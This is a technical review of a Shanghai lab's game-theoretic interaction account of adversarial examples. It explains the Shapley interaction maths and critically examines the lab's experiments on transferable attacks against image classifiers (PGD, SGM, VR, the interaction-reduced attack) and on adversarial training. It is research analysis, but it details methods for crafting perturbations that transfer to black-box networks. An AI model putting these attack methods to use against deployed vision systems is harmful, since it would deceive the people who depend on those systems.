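# Zhang Quanshi's lab on adversarial robustness and transferability: the interaction-based account

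## What an interaction is and how the lab applies it to adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly so that a neural network gives a wrong answer. The alteration is called an adversarial perturbation. For an image, it consists of small changes to pixel values, usually too faint for a person to notice. An attacker with full access to the network can use the gradient of the loss, the number that training reduces, to find a perturbation that increases the loss.

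A perturbation computed on one network (the source network) often fools another (the target network), even when their architectures differ. Transferability is how often this happens. It matters in practice because an attacker can compute the perturbation on a public substitute network, without access to the internals of the system under attack. The most widely used defence against adversarial examples is adversarial training, in which developers generate them during training and train the network to classify them correctly.

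Zhang Quanshi (Quanshi Zhang on his papers) has worked on all three phenomena at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. The John Hopcroft Center's *Quanshi Zhang* page lists him as an associate professor leading a group on explainable AI, and the group publishes its code under the name Lab for Interpretability and Theory-Driven Deep Learning. The group starts from the idea that the effect of a pixel in a perturbation depends on other pixels. For example, several pixels may form an edge that stops working when a few of them are missing. The group measures this dependence with the interaction, a score from cooperative game theory.

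The lab sets out this account in three papers. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting and Boosting Adversarial Transferability* (ICLR 2021), Wang, Ren and colleagues (2020) claim that perturbations transfer better when their parts interact less, and they build an attack that penalises interaction. In *Proving Common Mechanisms Shared by Twelve Methods of Boosting Adversarial Transferability*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022) claim that twelve attacks other researchers designed to transfer well all reduce interaction. Quanshi Zhang's page on the dblp bibliography lists this second paper only as a preprint.

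The third paper, *Towards a Unified Game-Theoretic View of Adversarial Perturbations and Robustness* (NeurIPS 2021), examines the images under attack rather than the perturbations. Ren, Zhang and colleagues claim that attacks mainly disturb interactions that depend on much of the image, and that adversarial training makes those interactions more robust. The paper also circulated as *Game-theoretic Understanding of Adversarially Learned Features* and *A Unified Game-Theoretic Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness*. A related paper from the group, *Interpreting Attributions and Interactions of Adversarial Attacks* (2021), by Xin Wang, Shuyun Lin and others, uses similar tools to study which parts of a perturbation make the attack work.

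### The Shapley value

Cooperative game theory studies, among other things, how to divide the joint winnings of a group among its members. A game in this sense is a set $N$ of $n$ players together with a function $v$ that gives a number, the reward, to every subset of them. The players need not be people and need not choose anything. A player is just a part that can be present or absent. Here is a game with three:

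| Players present | none | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1, 2 | 1, 3 | 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward $v$ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 4 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 6 |

Players 1 and 2 bring in 1 apiece when alone and 4 as a pair, so it is not obvious how much of the final 6 belongs to each. Lloyd Shapley's answer, from 1953, is to let the players join one after another, note how far the reward rises when player $i$ arrives, and average over every possible joining sequence:

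$$\phi(i)=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

The fraction is the proportion of joining orders in which exactly the players in $S$ come before $i$. Three players can join in six orders. Player 1 joins first in two of them and adds 1 each time. In one order it joins after only player 2 and adds 3, and in another it joins after only player 3 and adds 1. In the last two it joins last and adds 4.5 each time. The average is 15/6, or 2.5. Player 2 makes the same contributions and also gets 2.5, player 3 gets 1, and the shares sum to 6.

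The Shapley value has four desirable properties: the shares sum to the total reward (less whatever the empty set earns), interchangeable players get equal shares, a player who adds the same amount to every group gets that amount, and adding two games together adds each player's shares. Fujimoto, Kojadinovic and Marichal point out in *Axiomatic characterizations of probabilistic and cardinal-probabilistic interaction indices* that no other rule has all four. These properties determine how to divide the reward, but someone must first decide what the players are, what it means for one to be absent, and what $v$ measures.

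### The interaction between two players

A share of 2.5 conceals that player 1 is worth far more in player 2's company than out of it. To capture this, pick two players $i$ and $j$ and a set $S$ of others who are already present. Write $a_i(S)=v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)$ for what player $i$ adds on joining $S$, and subtract it from what the same player adds when $j$ is there too:

$$\Delta v(i,j,S)=a_i(S\cup\{j\})-a_i(S)$$

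Grabisch, Marichal and Roubens, in *Equivalent Representations of Set Functions*, call this the marginal interaction of $i$ and $j$ given $S$. It is positive when the two together add more than the sum of what each adds separately, negative when they interfere with or duplicate each other, and zero when their effects simply add up.

The result depends on who else is present, so the next step is to average. The interaction of order $m$ is the average over all sets $S$ of exactly $m$ other players, and the overall interaction is the plain average over the orders:

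$$I_{ij}^{(m)}=\mathbb{E}_{|S|=m}\bigl[\Delta v(i,j,S)\bigr],\qquad I_{ij}=\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{m=0}^{n-2}I_{ij}^{(m)}$$

In the example, player 3 is absent at order 0, so the interaction between players 1 and 2 is (4 − 1) − (1 − 0) = 2. At order 1, player 3 is present, and the interaction is (6 − 1.5) − (1.5 − 0.5) = 3.5. The overall interaction is 2.75.

| Pair | Order 0 | Order 1 | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
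| 1 and 2 | 2 | 3.5 | 2.75 |
| 1 and 3 | 0 | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| 2 and 3 | 0 | 1.5 | 0.75 |

Players 1 and 3 show why splitting the interaction into orders is useful. They do not interact by themselves and help each other only when player 2 is present.

The overall quantity is the Shapley interaction index, which predates its use on neural networks. According to Fujimoto and colleagues, Guillermo Owen first proposed it for pairs, Murofushi and Soneda rediscovered it two decades later, and Grabisch extended it to larger groups. Roubens and Grabisch then derived it from axioms in *An axiomatic approach to the concept of interaction among players* (1999). The lab's own contribution was to study each order separately, which Hao Zhang, Xu Cheng and others did in a *Technical Note* (2020).

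Wang and colleagues prove that the index also equals the change in one player's Shapley value when the other goes from always absent to always present, which is a more intuitive way to understand it. Player 1's Shapley value in the remaining game is 1 when player 2 is always absent and 3.75 when player 2 is always present, so the difference is again 2.75.

The index gives every order the same weight, however many sets of players fall under it. An alternative, the Banzhaf interaction index, gives every set the same weight. With hundreds of players, nearly all sets contain about half of them, so very low and very high orders have little effect on the Banzhaf index. The two indices agree in the three-player game because each order has only one possible set. In their 2022 preprint, Zhang and colleagues mistakenly define $I^{(m)}$ with a sum over sets, although the formula for the overall interaction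 needs the average. The three-player example doesn't reveal this error because the sum and the average are equal when there is only one set.

### Rebuilding the total from interactions

The Shapley value splits into orders too. Write $\phi^{(m)}(i)$ for what player $i$ adds on average when exactly $m$ others are present. For player 1 the figures are 1, 2 and 4.5, and their mean is the Shapley value of 2.5. Ren, Zhang and colleagues, in the supplement to *A Unified Game-Theoretic Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness*, prove that the step from one figure to the next is an average interaction:

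$$\phi^{(m+1)}(i)-\phi^{(m)}(i)=\mathbb{E}_{j\neq i}\bigl[I_{ij}^{(m)}\bigr]$$

Player 1's first step, from 1 to 2, is the mean of the order-0 interactions with players 2 and 3, which are 2 and 0. The second step, 2.5, is the mean of 3.5 and 1.5. An interaction of order $m$ thus feeds into every later figure, that is, into $n-1-m$ of the $n$ figures that make up the Shapley value. Adding up the Shapley values of all players gives the identity on which the robustness paper rests:

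$$v(N)=v(\emptyset)+\sum_{i}\bigl[v(\{i\})-v(\emptyset)\bigr]+\sum_{m=0}^{n-2}w_m\sum_{(i,j)}I_{ij}^{(m)},\qquad w_m=\frac{1}{n}\Bigl(1-\frac{m}{n-1}\Bigr)$$

Here $w_m$ is the weight of order $m$, and the last sum runs over ordered pairs of different players, so each pair counts twice. In the example the single players contribute 1 + 1 + 0.5 = 2.5. The order-0 interactions sum to 4 over ordered pairs and have weight 1/3; the order-1 interactions sum to 13 and have weight 1/6. Together they supply 3.5, and the total comes to 6, as it should. (Counting each pair once would give 4.25.)

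The identity holds exactly for any function $v$, whether its values come from a trained network or are random numbers, so any finding about adversarial examples must come from the measured values of the terms. The identity weights interactions by order. With 256 players, an interaction of order 0 has weight 1/256 and one of order 254, the highest, has weight 1/65,280. A large change in a high-order interaction may therefore change the output very little, and a graph of raw interactions can look quite different from a graph of their weighted contributions.

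Computing every interaction takes the reward of all $2^n$ subsets, which is hopeless for an image. The average over all pairs is much cheaper. Adding up all the steps from $\phi^{(0)}(i)$ to $\phi^{(n-1)}(i)$ leaves only the two ends, what player $i$ adds when joining first and what it adds when joining last. This gives the shortcut that Wang and colleagues use:

$$\mathbb{E}_{i,j}[I_{ij}]=\frac{1}{n-1}\,\mathbb{E}_i\bigl[v(N)-v(N\setminus\{i\})-v(\{i\})+v(\emptyset)\bigr]$$

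For players 1, 2 and 3 the bracket comes to 3.5, 3.5 and 1.5, a sum of 8.5. The table of pairs gives the same figure: 2.75 + 0.75 + 0.75 is 4.25, and counting each pair in both directions doubles it to 8.5. Over six ordered pairs the average is about 1.42. (The 8.5 differs from the 3.5 in the decomposition because the latter discounts the higher order.)

The shortcut needs $2n+2$ evaluations of the network, or 514 for the 16 by 16 grid into which both transferability papers divide an image. It gives a single signed number in which positive and negative interactions can cancel, and it cannot separate interactions of different orders. The formula uses only sets of 0, 1, $n-1$ and $n$ players, so the result does not depend on the network's output when an intermediate number of players is present.

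### Two different games

All of this mathematics leaves open what the players are, and the three papers do not agree on it.

In the two transferability papers, the players are units of the perturbation, either single pixels or cells of a grid laid over it. Where a unit is absent, the image keeps its original pixels, so the empty set gives the clean image and the full set gives the adversarial example. The reward is the attacking utility, which measures how far the units present push the network towards a wrong answer. If the three players in the example are cells of a perturbation, cells 1 and 2 each do 1 point of damage alone but 4 points together, so their positive interaction strengthens the attack.

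The two papers measure the damage differently. For Wang and colleagues it is a margin between scores,

$$v(S)=\max_{k\neq y}h_k(x_S)-h_y(x_S)$$

where $x_S$ is the image $x$ with only the perturbation units in $S$ switched on, $y$ is its true class, and $h_k$ is the network's raw score for class $k$ before it converts scores into probabilities. For Zhang and colleagues it is the rise in the loss, $v(S)=\mathrm{Loss}(x_S)-\mathrm{Loss}(x)$. The substitution is not innocent. Take a purely linear classifier with two classes. Its margin is a sum of separate effects, so every interaction is exactly zero. The usual cross-entropy loss curves upwards as the margin worsens, and on the same classifier any two units that both push towards the wrong class have a positive interaction.

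The robustness paper uses a different game, in which the players are the pixels or regions of the image. Ren and colleagues mask an absent player by replacing it with its average value over many input samples, so the empty set is the fully masked image and the full set is the whole image. The reward is $v(S)=\log p(y=c)$, the logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to class $c$ given only the regions in $S$. The class is either the true one or the one the network wrongly picks after the attack. A logarithm of a probability cannot exceed zero, so the example's rewards must be read as gains over the fully masked image. This is allowed because subtracting a constant from every reward changes no interaction. A positive interaction between regions 1 and 2 here means that they support class $c$ more together than separately, which helps the network when $c$ is the true class.

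Ren and colleagues compute the interactions on the clean image and on its adversarial version, then subtract, rather than treating the perturbation as a player. The fully masked images are identical, so the empty-set term cancels. They also drop the single-player terms, reasoning that one pixel by itself usually matters little. This assumes that the network's single-player terms are also small in total, but many small terms can add up to a large one.

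| | Transferability papers | Robustness paper |
|---|---|---|
| Player | A unit of the perturbation | A pixel or region of the image |
| Absent player | Original pixels, unperturbed | Masked with an average value |
| Nobody present | Clean image | Fully masked image |
| Reward | Push towards a wrong answer | Log-probability of a chosen class |
| High order | Many other units perturbed | Many other regions visible |

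"Interaction" therefore refers to two different quantities. The interaction between the units of a perturbation describes how their damage adds up on an otherwise intact image. Even if it is weak, the perturbation may still disrupt the interactions between regions of the image, whether high-order or low-order. Using a result about one quantity to support a claim about the other requires a separate argument or measurement.

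## The attack experiments on transferability

The lab tested its claim about transfer by correlating interaction with transfer and by running the attack that penalises interaction. In both tests, it measured the interactions between perturbation units on the source network.

### The correlation between interaction and transfer

Wang and colleagues took images from the validation set of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, and attacked them on four convolutional networks: ResNet-34, ResNet-152, DenseNet-121 and DenseNet-201. They tested perturbations from each ResNet on the DenseNets, and vice versa. They measured transfer utility, which is how far a perturbation moves the target network's margin towards a wrong class. A perturbation can score well without changing the target network's predicted class.

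To obtain perturbations with different interactions, they varied the attack's penalty on size. The attack minimises

$$-\mathrm{Loss}(x+\delta)+c\,\lVert\delta\rVert_p^p$$

where $\delta$ is the perturbation, $c$ sets the strength of the penalty, and $p$ is 2 or 5. A higher $p$ falls more heavily on large changes to single pixels. Larger perturbations tend to have larger interactions, so the attack stops once the $L_2$ norm of $\delta$ (the square root of the sum of squared pixel changes) reaches a fixed value. All the perturbations therefore have the same overall size.

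Each point on the graphs is an average over all the images for one choice of $c$ and $p$. Zhang and colleagues used 50 images. Both papers report a strong negative Pearson correlation, but neither gives coefficients in its main text.

This correlation is across settings of a single attack, so it doesn't compare the twelve transfer methods that the 2022 paper sets out to explain. Averaging also removes the variation between images, so the averages could correlate almost perfectly even if interaction predicted little about whether a particular perturbation would transfer. And changing $c$ or $p$ can change other things that might affect both interaction and transfer, such as how evenly the attack spreads its changes over the image or how many steps it needs to reach the fixed size.

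An appendix to the ICLR paper does compare methods. The baseline is projected gradient descent (PGD), the ordinary multi-step attack, which recomputes the loss gradient after each of many small steps. The skip gradient method (SGM) gives more weight to gradients that pass through a network's skip connections, which carry a signal past some of its layers. The variance-reduced (VR) attack averages gradients over copies of the image with random noise added. The average interactions on each source network were:

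| Attack | ResNet-34 | ResNet-152 | DenseNet-121 | DenseNet-201 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 0.422 | 0.926 | 0.909 | 0.784 |
| SGM | −0.012 | 0.037 | 0.395 | 0.308 |
| VR | 0.097 | 0.270 | 0.242 | 0.137 |

Both SGM and VR transfer much better than PGD, so the table fits the hypothesis. Comparing SGM with VR is a harder test, because SGM has the lower interaction on the ResNets and VR on the DenseNets. In the paper's success rates, the attack with the lower interaction transfers better in 18 of 26 pairs of source and target networks. With the 2022 rerun's success rates, it does so in 21, with one tie. This is some support, but from only two attacks and four source networks. The appendix also does not mention matching the sizes of these perturbations.

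The score is no guide to choosing a source network. PGD perturbations from DenseNet-121 have more than twice the interaction of those from ResNet-34, yet they transfer better to all seven target networks in the paper's main tests. (Networks can produce raw scores on different scales, so their interactions may not be comparable in the first place.)

### An attack that penalises interaction

The interaction-reduced (IR) attack maximises the usual loss minus $\lambda$ times an interaction penalty. Even with the shortcut formula, computing the average interaction exactly at every step would be slow. Wang and colleagues instead draw 32 random groups of 32 grid cells and average the following score over the groups:

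$$v(N)-v(N\setminus B)-v(B)+v(\emptyset)$$

Here $B$ is the group and $N$ is all 256 cells. The score compares the damage from the full perturbation with the sum of the damage from the group alone and the damage from the remaining cells alone. If cells interact only in pairs, the score equals the sum of the 32 × 224 interactions between cells inside the group and cells outside it. Lowering the score therefore lowers the average interaction.

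Wang and colleagues ran each attack for 100 steps and usually changed each pixel by at most 16/255 of the full brightness range. They set $\lambda$ to 1 for ResNets and 2 for other source networks. Zhang and colleagues later repeated the tests on 1,000 images, running each attack three times. The table gives some of the success rates, in per cent, before and after adding the interaction loss.

| Source and target | Attack | 2021 | 2022 |
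|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-201 to Inception-v4 | PGD | 37.6 → 63.0 | 36.5 → 63.7 |
| ResNet-34 to ResNet-152 | PGD | 59.6 → 85.1 | 59.2 → 84.7 |
| ResNet-34 to ensemble-trained Inception-v3 | PGD | 9.8 → 29.8 | 9.8 → 26.5 |
| DenseNet-201 to Inception-ResNet-v2 | SGM | 68.2 → 81.2 | 68.8 → 81.5 |
| DenseNet-201 to ResNet-152 | SGM | 93.5 → 91.1 | 92.4 → 91.8 |
| DenseNet-121 to DenseNet-201 | SGM | 98.5 → 94.3 | 98.0 → 94.3 |

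Training on adversarial examples computed on other networks makes the ensemble-trained network harder to fool by transfer. The gains over PGD exceed ten percentage points for most pairs and are far larger than the variation between repeats. For transfer from DenseNet-201 to Inception-v4, the standard deviations in the rerun are 0.9 and 0.6 points.

Success fell in the last two rows, where SGM already succeeds more than 90% of the time. Something similar happened when Wang and colleagues attacked ResNet-34, ResNet-152 and DenseNet-121 jointly. The interaction loss lowered success on DenseNet-201 from 96.8% to 94.0%, but raised it on Inception-ResNet-v2 from 59.1% to 78.4%. The loss seems to reduce success slightly on targets that are already easy and increase it much more on harder ones.

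HybridIR has the highest rates. It combines the interaction loss with SGM, VR and the momentum iterative (MI) attack, which carries part of the earlier gradients into each step. From ResNet-34 to Inception-v4, for example, HybridIR reached 73.9% in 2021, against 65.4% for SGM with the interaction loss. The main tables in both papers leave out the combination of SGM, VR and MI without the interaction loss, so they don't show how much the loss contributes to HybridIR's success.

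### Choosing when to stop

The success of some attacks peaks partway through and then declines. Wang and colleagues saw this with MI and worried that comparing attacks after a fixed number of steps would be unfair, so they used a leave-one-out rule. For each image, they found the step at which the attack fooled the target network on the largest share of the *other* images, then scored the image using its own perturbation from that step.

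A real black-box attacker couldn't find the best stopping point without trying many perturbations on the target and seeing its outputs. The reported rates are for each attack at roughly that point, so an attacker who had to choose the step in advance would usually do somewhat worse. The stopping rule doesn't obviously favour IR, since the competing attacks benefit from it too. Zhang and colleagues also dropped the rule for the ensemble-trained targets, and the interaction loss still raised the success rate from 9.8% to 26.5%, so the gain doesn't depend on the rule, at least on those targets.

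### Does lower interaction cause the gains?

Transfer improved when Wang and colleagues penalized interaction, which supports a causal link. Success also rose as they increased the penalty's weight, $\lambda$. But the penalty changes more than the interaction, so the improvement may have another cause.

Suppose the attacker measures damage in the same way in the main loss and in the penalty, and sets $\lambda$ to 1. For one group $B$, the objective becomes

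$$v(N)-\bigl[v(N\setminus B)\text{-terms}\bigr]=v(N\setminus B)+v(B)-v(\emptyset)$$

where the bracket stands for the whole penalty, $v(N)-v(N\setminus B)-v(B)+v(\emptyset)$, whose first term cancels the $v(N)$ in front of it. The full perturbation has dropped out. What remains is an attack that tries to make each of two partial perturbations do damage by itself, averaged over 32 random ways of splitting the grid. With $\lambda$ at 2, the full perturbation even gets a negative weight.

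An attack that uses the interaction loss resembles existing methods that improve transfer without using game theory. VR averages gradients over noisy copies of an image, and other attacks use randomly resized, shifted or masked copies. This averaging makes a perturbation less likely to rely on details that matter only for one exact input to one network. The interaction loss also averages over up to 64 partial perturbations at each step, whereas PGD uses one gradient. The IR experiments don't separate the effect of lower interaction from that of averaging. A test could separate them by holding the averaging fixed while changing the interaction, or by lowering the interaction some other way.

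The lab's own tables raise a further difficulty for the claim that low interaction is the main reason attacks transfer. If it were, IR, which targets interaction directly, should do especially well. Yet VR without the interaction loss beats IR added to plain PGD in 24 of 26 pairs of networks in the 2021 results, and in 23 of 26 in the rerun. SGM beats it in 25 of 26 both times. In 2021, for example, IR reached 63.0% from DenseNet-121 to Inception-v4, and VR reached 79.0%. VR's average interaction is still positive on all four source networks, while Wang and colleagues report that the interaction loss pushes perturbations towards more negative interactions. VR must therefore have some advantage that the interaction score does not measure.

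Another possible explanation for transferability is flatness, meaning that the loss changes little when the adversarial example moves slightly. In *Transferability Bound Theory*, Fan, Li and colleagues examine the theory behind what they describe as a prevailing belief that flatter adversarial examples transfer better. For small perturbations, the interaction between two units depends on the second derivatives of the loss with respect to the input, which also describe how sharply the loss curves. An attack that lowers interaction may therefore also find flatter regions, so either lower interaction or greater flatness could explain a rise in transfer.

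Wang and colleagues also computed perturbations on ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121 using only the interaction loss, and compared them with random noise of the same maximum size. The perturbations still transferred moderately well. The lab suggests that they weaken interactions inside the network and so damage the patterns it uses to recognise the image. The experiment did not measure the interactions between parts of the image that this explanation concerns.

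A simpler possibility is that the interaction loss still rewards damage even without the main loss. It contains the attacking utility, which depends on the true class, so the attack still has information about which answers are wrong. Suppose a group of cells does 10 points of damage alone, the remaining cells also do 10, and all of them together do 12. The interaction score is 12 − 10 − 10 = −8. An attack can thus reach a very negative score by making each part harmful enough to fool the network on its own.

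### Tests by other researchers

The results so far come from the lab itself. ICLR accepted the paper by Wang and colleagues as a poster, but peer reviewers do not rerun the attacks. Independent benchmarks matter because success rates depend heavily on the number of steps, the source network and the stopping rule.

Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, compare many attacks under the same settings, using 1,000 images and ten-step untargeted attacks computed on ResNet-50. They report that some published methods do not beat established baselines under these settings. The gradient-based attacks they test include three of the twelve methods in the lab's 2022 paper: MI; the patch-wise iterative (PI) attack, which moves changes that exceed the pixel limit onto neighbouring pixels; and reverse adversarial perturbation (RAP), which looks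 for flat regions of the loss. All three transfer better than the ordinary multi-step attack to every target tested, which agrees with how the lab classifies them, as methods that boost transferability.

The order of the methods depends on the target, however. These are the success rates of MI and PI, in per cent:

| Target | Type | MI | PI |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | Convolutional | 57.9 | 74.9 |
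| Inception-v3 | Convolutional | 37.4 | 57.9 |
| ViT | Vision transformer | 14.5 | 16.3 |
| PiT | Vision transformer | 22.5 | 16.9 |
| Swin | Vision transformer | 28.1 | 20.6 |

The average interaction depends only on the perturbation and the source network, so MI and PI rank the same on this measure for every target network. It therefore cannot explain why PI transfers better than MI to VGG-16 but worse to Swin. Explaining transfer between two particular networks also requires some measure of how the target differs from the source.

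The lab's hypothesis came from the observation that multi-step attacks transfer worse than single-step ones, which follow the loss gradient only once. In experiments by Wang, Ge and colleagues, the single-step attack fools VGG-16 on 54.6% of images, while the ordinary ten-step attack fools it on 36.5%. But *On Strength and Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2021), a workshop paper, reports that increasing the number of iterations improves both success on the source network and transfer. Taking more steps therefore does not always make a perturbation more specific to its source.

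The lab tested the interaction loss on convolutional image classifiers, and its success rates don't carry over to newer kinds of model. In the 2026 benchmark, the ordinary multi-step attack from ResNet-50 fools ViT only 7.5% of the time, while a stronger gradient-based attack called GRA reaches 46.3%. Research on transfer has also moved to models that handle both images and text. *X-Transfer Attacks*, by Huang, Erfani and colleagues, presents a single perturbation that works across many images and deceives various versions of CLIP, a model that matches images with text, and larger vision-language models built on it. The lab's experiments don't show whether penalising interaction would help in either setting.

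## Measurements of interactions in standard and adversarially trained networks

The robustness paper tests its claim about high-order interactions by measuring how regions of an image interact before and after an attack.

### What changes under attack

Ren and colleagues compared standard and adversarially trained versions of six ImageNet classifiers: three ResNets, Wide-ResNet50-4, DenseNet-161 and VGG-16. They also tested PointNet++, which classifies three-dimensional shapes from sets of points. The PGD attacks could change each pixel by up to 32/255 of the brightness range. Because adversarially trained networks resist small perturbations better, the group matched the attacks by their effect on the network's output. Each untargeted attack, which accepts any wrong answer, lowered the raw score of the true class by about 8.

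The group divided each image into 256 cells, drew 200 random pairs of cells and measured each pair's interaction in 100 random contexts per order. In the standard ResNet-18, the average interaction fell from 0.01 to −0.059 at order 0.95n, where about 95% of the cells are visible, but fell only a little below order 0.5n. High-order interactions supporting the wrong class rose. The group found the same pattern in a ResNet-50 trained with randomized smoothing, a defence that adds random noise to the input.

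In the identity that reconstructs the output, an interaction of order 0.95n has about a twentieth of the weight of one of order 0. The paper's supplement divides the total change in ResNet-18 among eleven orders. The table gives the weighted change for seven of these orders as a percentage of the largest weighted change in the same network.

| Order | Standard: share of raw change (%) | Standard: weighted | Adversarially trained: share of raw change (%) | Adversarially trained: weighted |
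|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1n | 0.3 | 13 | 1.6 | 29 |
| 0.3n | 0.8 | 26 | 5.5 | 78 |
| 0.4n | 1.4 | 40 | 8.2 | 100 |
| 0.5n | 2.1 | 50 | 9.5 | 96 |
| 0.7n | 6.6 | 93 | 10.0 | 61 |
| 0.9n | 21.9 | 100 | 14.4 | 28 |
| 0.95n | 38.3 | 84 | 16.0 | 15 |

In the standard network, the raw change rises steeply up to the highest order, but the weighted change is roughly level from order 0.7n onwards. In the adversarially trained network, the weighted change peaks at middle orders and is small at order 0.95n. The claim that attacks mainly affect high orders therefore holds less strongly for the standard network after weighting, and holds for the adversarially trained network only before weighting.

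### What an average over all pairs measures

Write $\bar v(m)$ for the average reward over all sets of $m$ visible cells. Averaging the interaction over every pair gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{i,j}\bigl[I_{ij}^{(m)}\bigr]=\bar v(m+2)-2\bar v(m+1)+\bar v(m)$$

In the three-player game, $\bar v$ takes the values 0, 0.83, 2.33 and 6. The formula gives 0.67 at order 0 and 2.17 at order 1, which are the means of the two columns in the table of pairs. The average interaction is therefore the bend in a single curve of the network's confidence against the number of visible cells, so it doesn't show which cells interact.

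This suggests a simpler explanation of the main result. PGD optimises the perturbation for the complete image, and masking a cell also removes the part of the perturbation in that cell. With most cells masked, the clean and adversarial images look nearly the same to the network. Their curves separate only as the last cells appear, which is measured as a change in high-order interactions. An attack that loses its effect under masking could produce this change whether or not it disrupts complex visual concepts. Perturbations that fool adversarially trained networks are usually larger and may remain effective under more masking, which would move the change towards the middle orders. Repeating the measurement with attacks optimised for partly masked images would help distinguish these explanations.

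The reported sizes also don't fit the identity. If the sampled pairs are typical, order $m$ contributes $n-1-m$ times its average interaction to the output. For a 32-step attack on ResNet-18, Ren and colleagues report changes of 0.151 at order 0.7n, 0.334 at 0.8n and 0.548 at 0.9n. Changes of that size across orders 0.7n to 0.95n would lower the log-probability of the true class by roughly 900, which is implausible for a classifier whose raw scores moved by about 8 in the main experiment. The 200 pairs may not have been typical, since neighbouring cells, for example, could interact much more strongly than distant ones. The shape of the curves may still be informative, but their height doesn't reliably measure how much damage each order does.

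The group also compared interactions with image frequency, since other researchers had described adversarial perturbations as high-frequency patterns. High-order interactions separated clean from adversarial images better than frequency did. But interactions had an advantage because they are computed from the attacked network's output, which the attacker deliberately changed, while frequencies are computed from the image alone.

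### The lab's explanation of adversarial training

To explain why adversarial training protects high-order interactions, Ren and colleagues introduce a disentanglement score. It measures how consistently a pair of regions pushes the output in one direction across contexts:

$$D^{(m)}=\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{i\neq j}\,\frac{\bigl|\mathbb{E}_{|S|=m}[\Delta v(i,j,S)]\bigr|}{\mathbb{E}_{|S|=m}\bigl[|\Delta v(i,j,S)|\bigr]}$$

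Suppose a pair has an effect of 3 in one context and 1 in another. The average effect is 2 and the average size is 2, so the score is 1. If the effects are 3 and −1, the average effect is 1 and the average size is still 2, so the score is 0.5. Effects of 2 and −2 cancel and score 0. (With only 100 sampled contexts, effects of random sign would still score roughly 0.1.)

Adversarially trained networks scored higher than standard ones, especially at low orders. The group concludes that the low-order interactions in these networks are more specific to one category, and that this protects the high-order interactions built from them. In the group's example, an attacker who wants a network to classify a picture of a peacock as a bicycle must assemble the bicycle from small features that already indicate a peacock. This is difficult, so the attacker has to change the small features themselves.

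The score doesn't directly test whether an interaction is specific to a category. It is calculated for one category at a time, so a patch of blue water could consistently support both "duck" and "swan" and score 1 for each. The group also didn't change the low-order interactions to see whether the high-order ones became easier to attack, so adversarial training could raise the scores and the robustness without one causing the other.

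The group uses the same evidence to revise an earlier view that adversarial training teaches networks the shape of the foreground object. They argue that the learned features are mostly local shapes, because they correspond to low-order interactions. But order is the number of other regions visible, not the distance between the two being measured, so opposite ends of an animal can interact at order 0. The group's pictures of typical contexts support the link between low order and local features, but the definition of order doesn't guarantee it.

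### Proposition 1

The paper also offers a theoretical reason for the sensitivity of high orders. Proposition 1 replaces the log-probability with the entropy $H(Y|X_S)$, the uncertainty about the network's answer $Y$ given the visible regions $X_S$. The interaction then becomes an average of conditional mutual information:

$$I_{ij}^{(m)}=\mathbb{E}_{|S|=m}\bigl[MI(X_i;X_j;Y\,|\,X_S)\bigr]$$

The right-hand side measures the information about the answer that regions $i$ and $j$ share, once the regions in $S$ are known. The equation follows from writing each mutual information as a difference of entropies. The printed proof contains a sign error, but the result holds under the usual convention. The equation requires the network's outputs on differently masked images to come from one consistent probability distribution, which ordinary training doesn't ensure.

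The group then extends the argument to attacks, reasoning that a high-order interaction depends on more perturbed regions, so the perturbation affects it more. This step is informal and fails for some functions. For example, if the reward is a sum of each region's separate effect, every interaction is zero before and after the attack, however many perturbed regions surround the pair.

The change of reward is also a problem. Ren and colleagues argue that entropy moves roughly opposite to the log-probability of the true class, because a confident network has low entropy, but they limit this claim to correct predictions. After a successful attack, a network may be confidently wrong, with low entropy and a low probability for the true class. The two rewards then move together on the images the proposition is supposed to explain.

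### Four defence phenomena

Ren and colleagues apply their account to four findings about defences. The first concerns a method that detects adversarial examples by removing one pixel at a time and recording how much the output changes. This change measures what the pixel adds when all the others are present, the only component of its Shapley value that includes the highest-order interaction. If attacks disturb high-order interactions most, this component should reveal them. The account fits the method well, but one could expect the same result without considering interactions, because the method tests the image at the point where the attacker optimised it.

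The second concerns recovery. The group took adversarial examples and ran a further attack to restore the true class, counting the recovery as good if the result lay closer to the original image than the adversarial example did. These are the average distances from the original:

| Network | Training | Adversarial example | Recovered image |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Standard | 9.72 | 13.57 |
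| ResNet-18 | Adversarial | 18.69 | 11.45 |
| DenseNet-161 | Standard | 9.67 | 13.51 |
| DenseNet-161 | Adversarial | 18.55 | 13.26 |

The lab attributes the better recovery on adversarially trained networks to their low-order interactions, which it considers easier to restore. However, most of the difference comes from how far the adversarial examples were from the original images before recovery. For DenseNet, that distance was almost twice as large for the adversarially trained version as for the standard one, while the recovered images were about equally far from the originals for both.

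The third finding, by other researchers, is that adversarially trained networks rely more on low-rank features, the broad structure that remains after compressing an image by matrix decomposition. Ren and colleagues compressed adversarial images to a quarter of their full rank and found that high-order interactions rose again. This would be expected if the attack had caused the original fall, because compression removes fine detail, including much of the perturbation. The result doesn't establish that interaction order explains robustness better than rank.

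The last is cutout, a training method that hides a square of each image. The lab had earlier proved that dropping random inputs weakens interactions, and here it argues that dropping inputs mainly removes the high-order ones. To test this, the lab dropped random pixels from adversarial examples and counted how many examples the network then classified correctly. For comparison, it hid a square covering 25% of the image.

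| Network | Training | Cutout (%) | 10% dropped | 20% dropped | 30% dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Standard | 7.12 | 19.62 | 35.55 | 44.14 |
| ResNet-18 | Adversarial | 23.92 | 22.46 | 33.78 | 39.18 |
| DenseNet-161 | Standard | 11.32 | 27.16 | 46.15 | 56.35 |
| DenseNet-161 | Adversarial | 35.65 | 24.65 | 39.25 | 45.74 |

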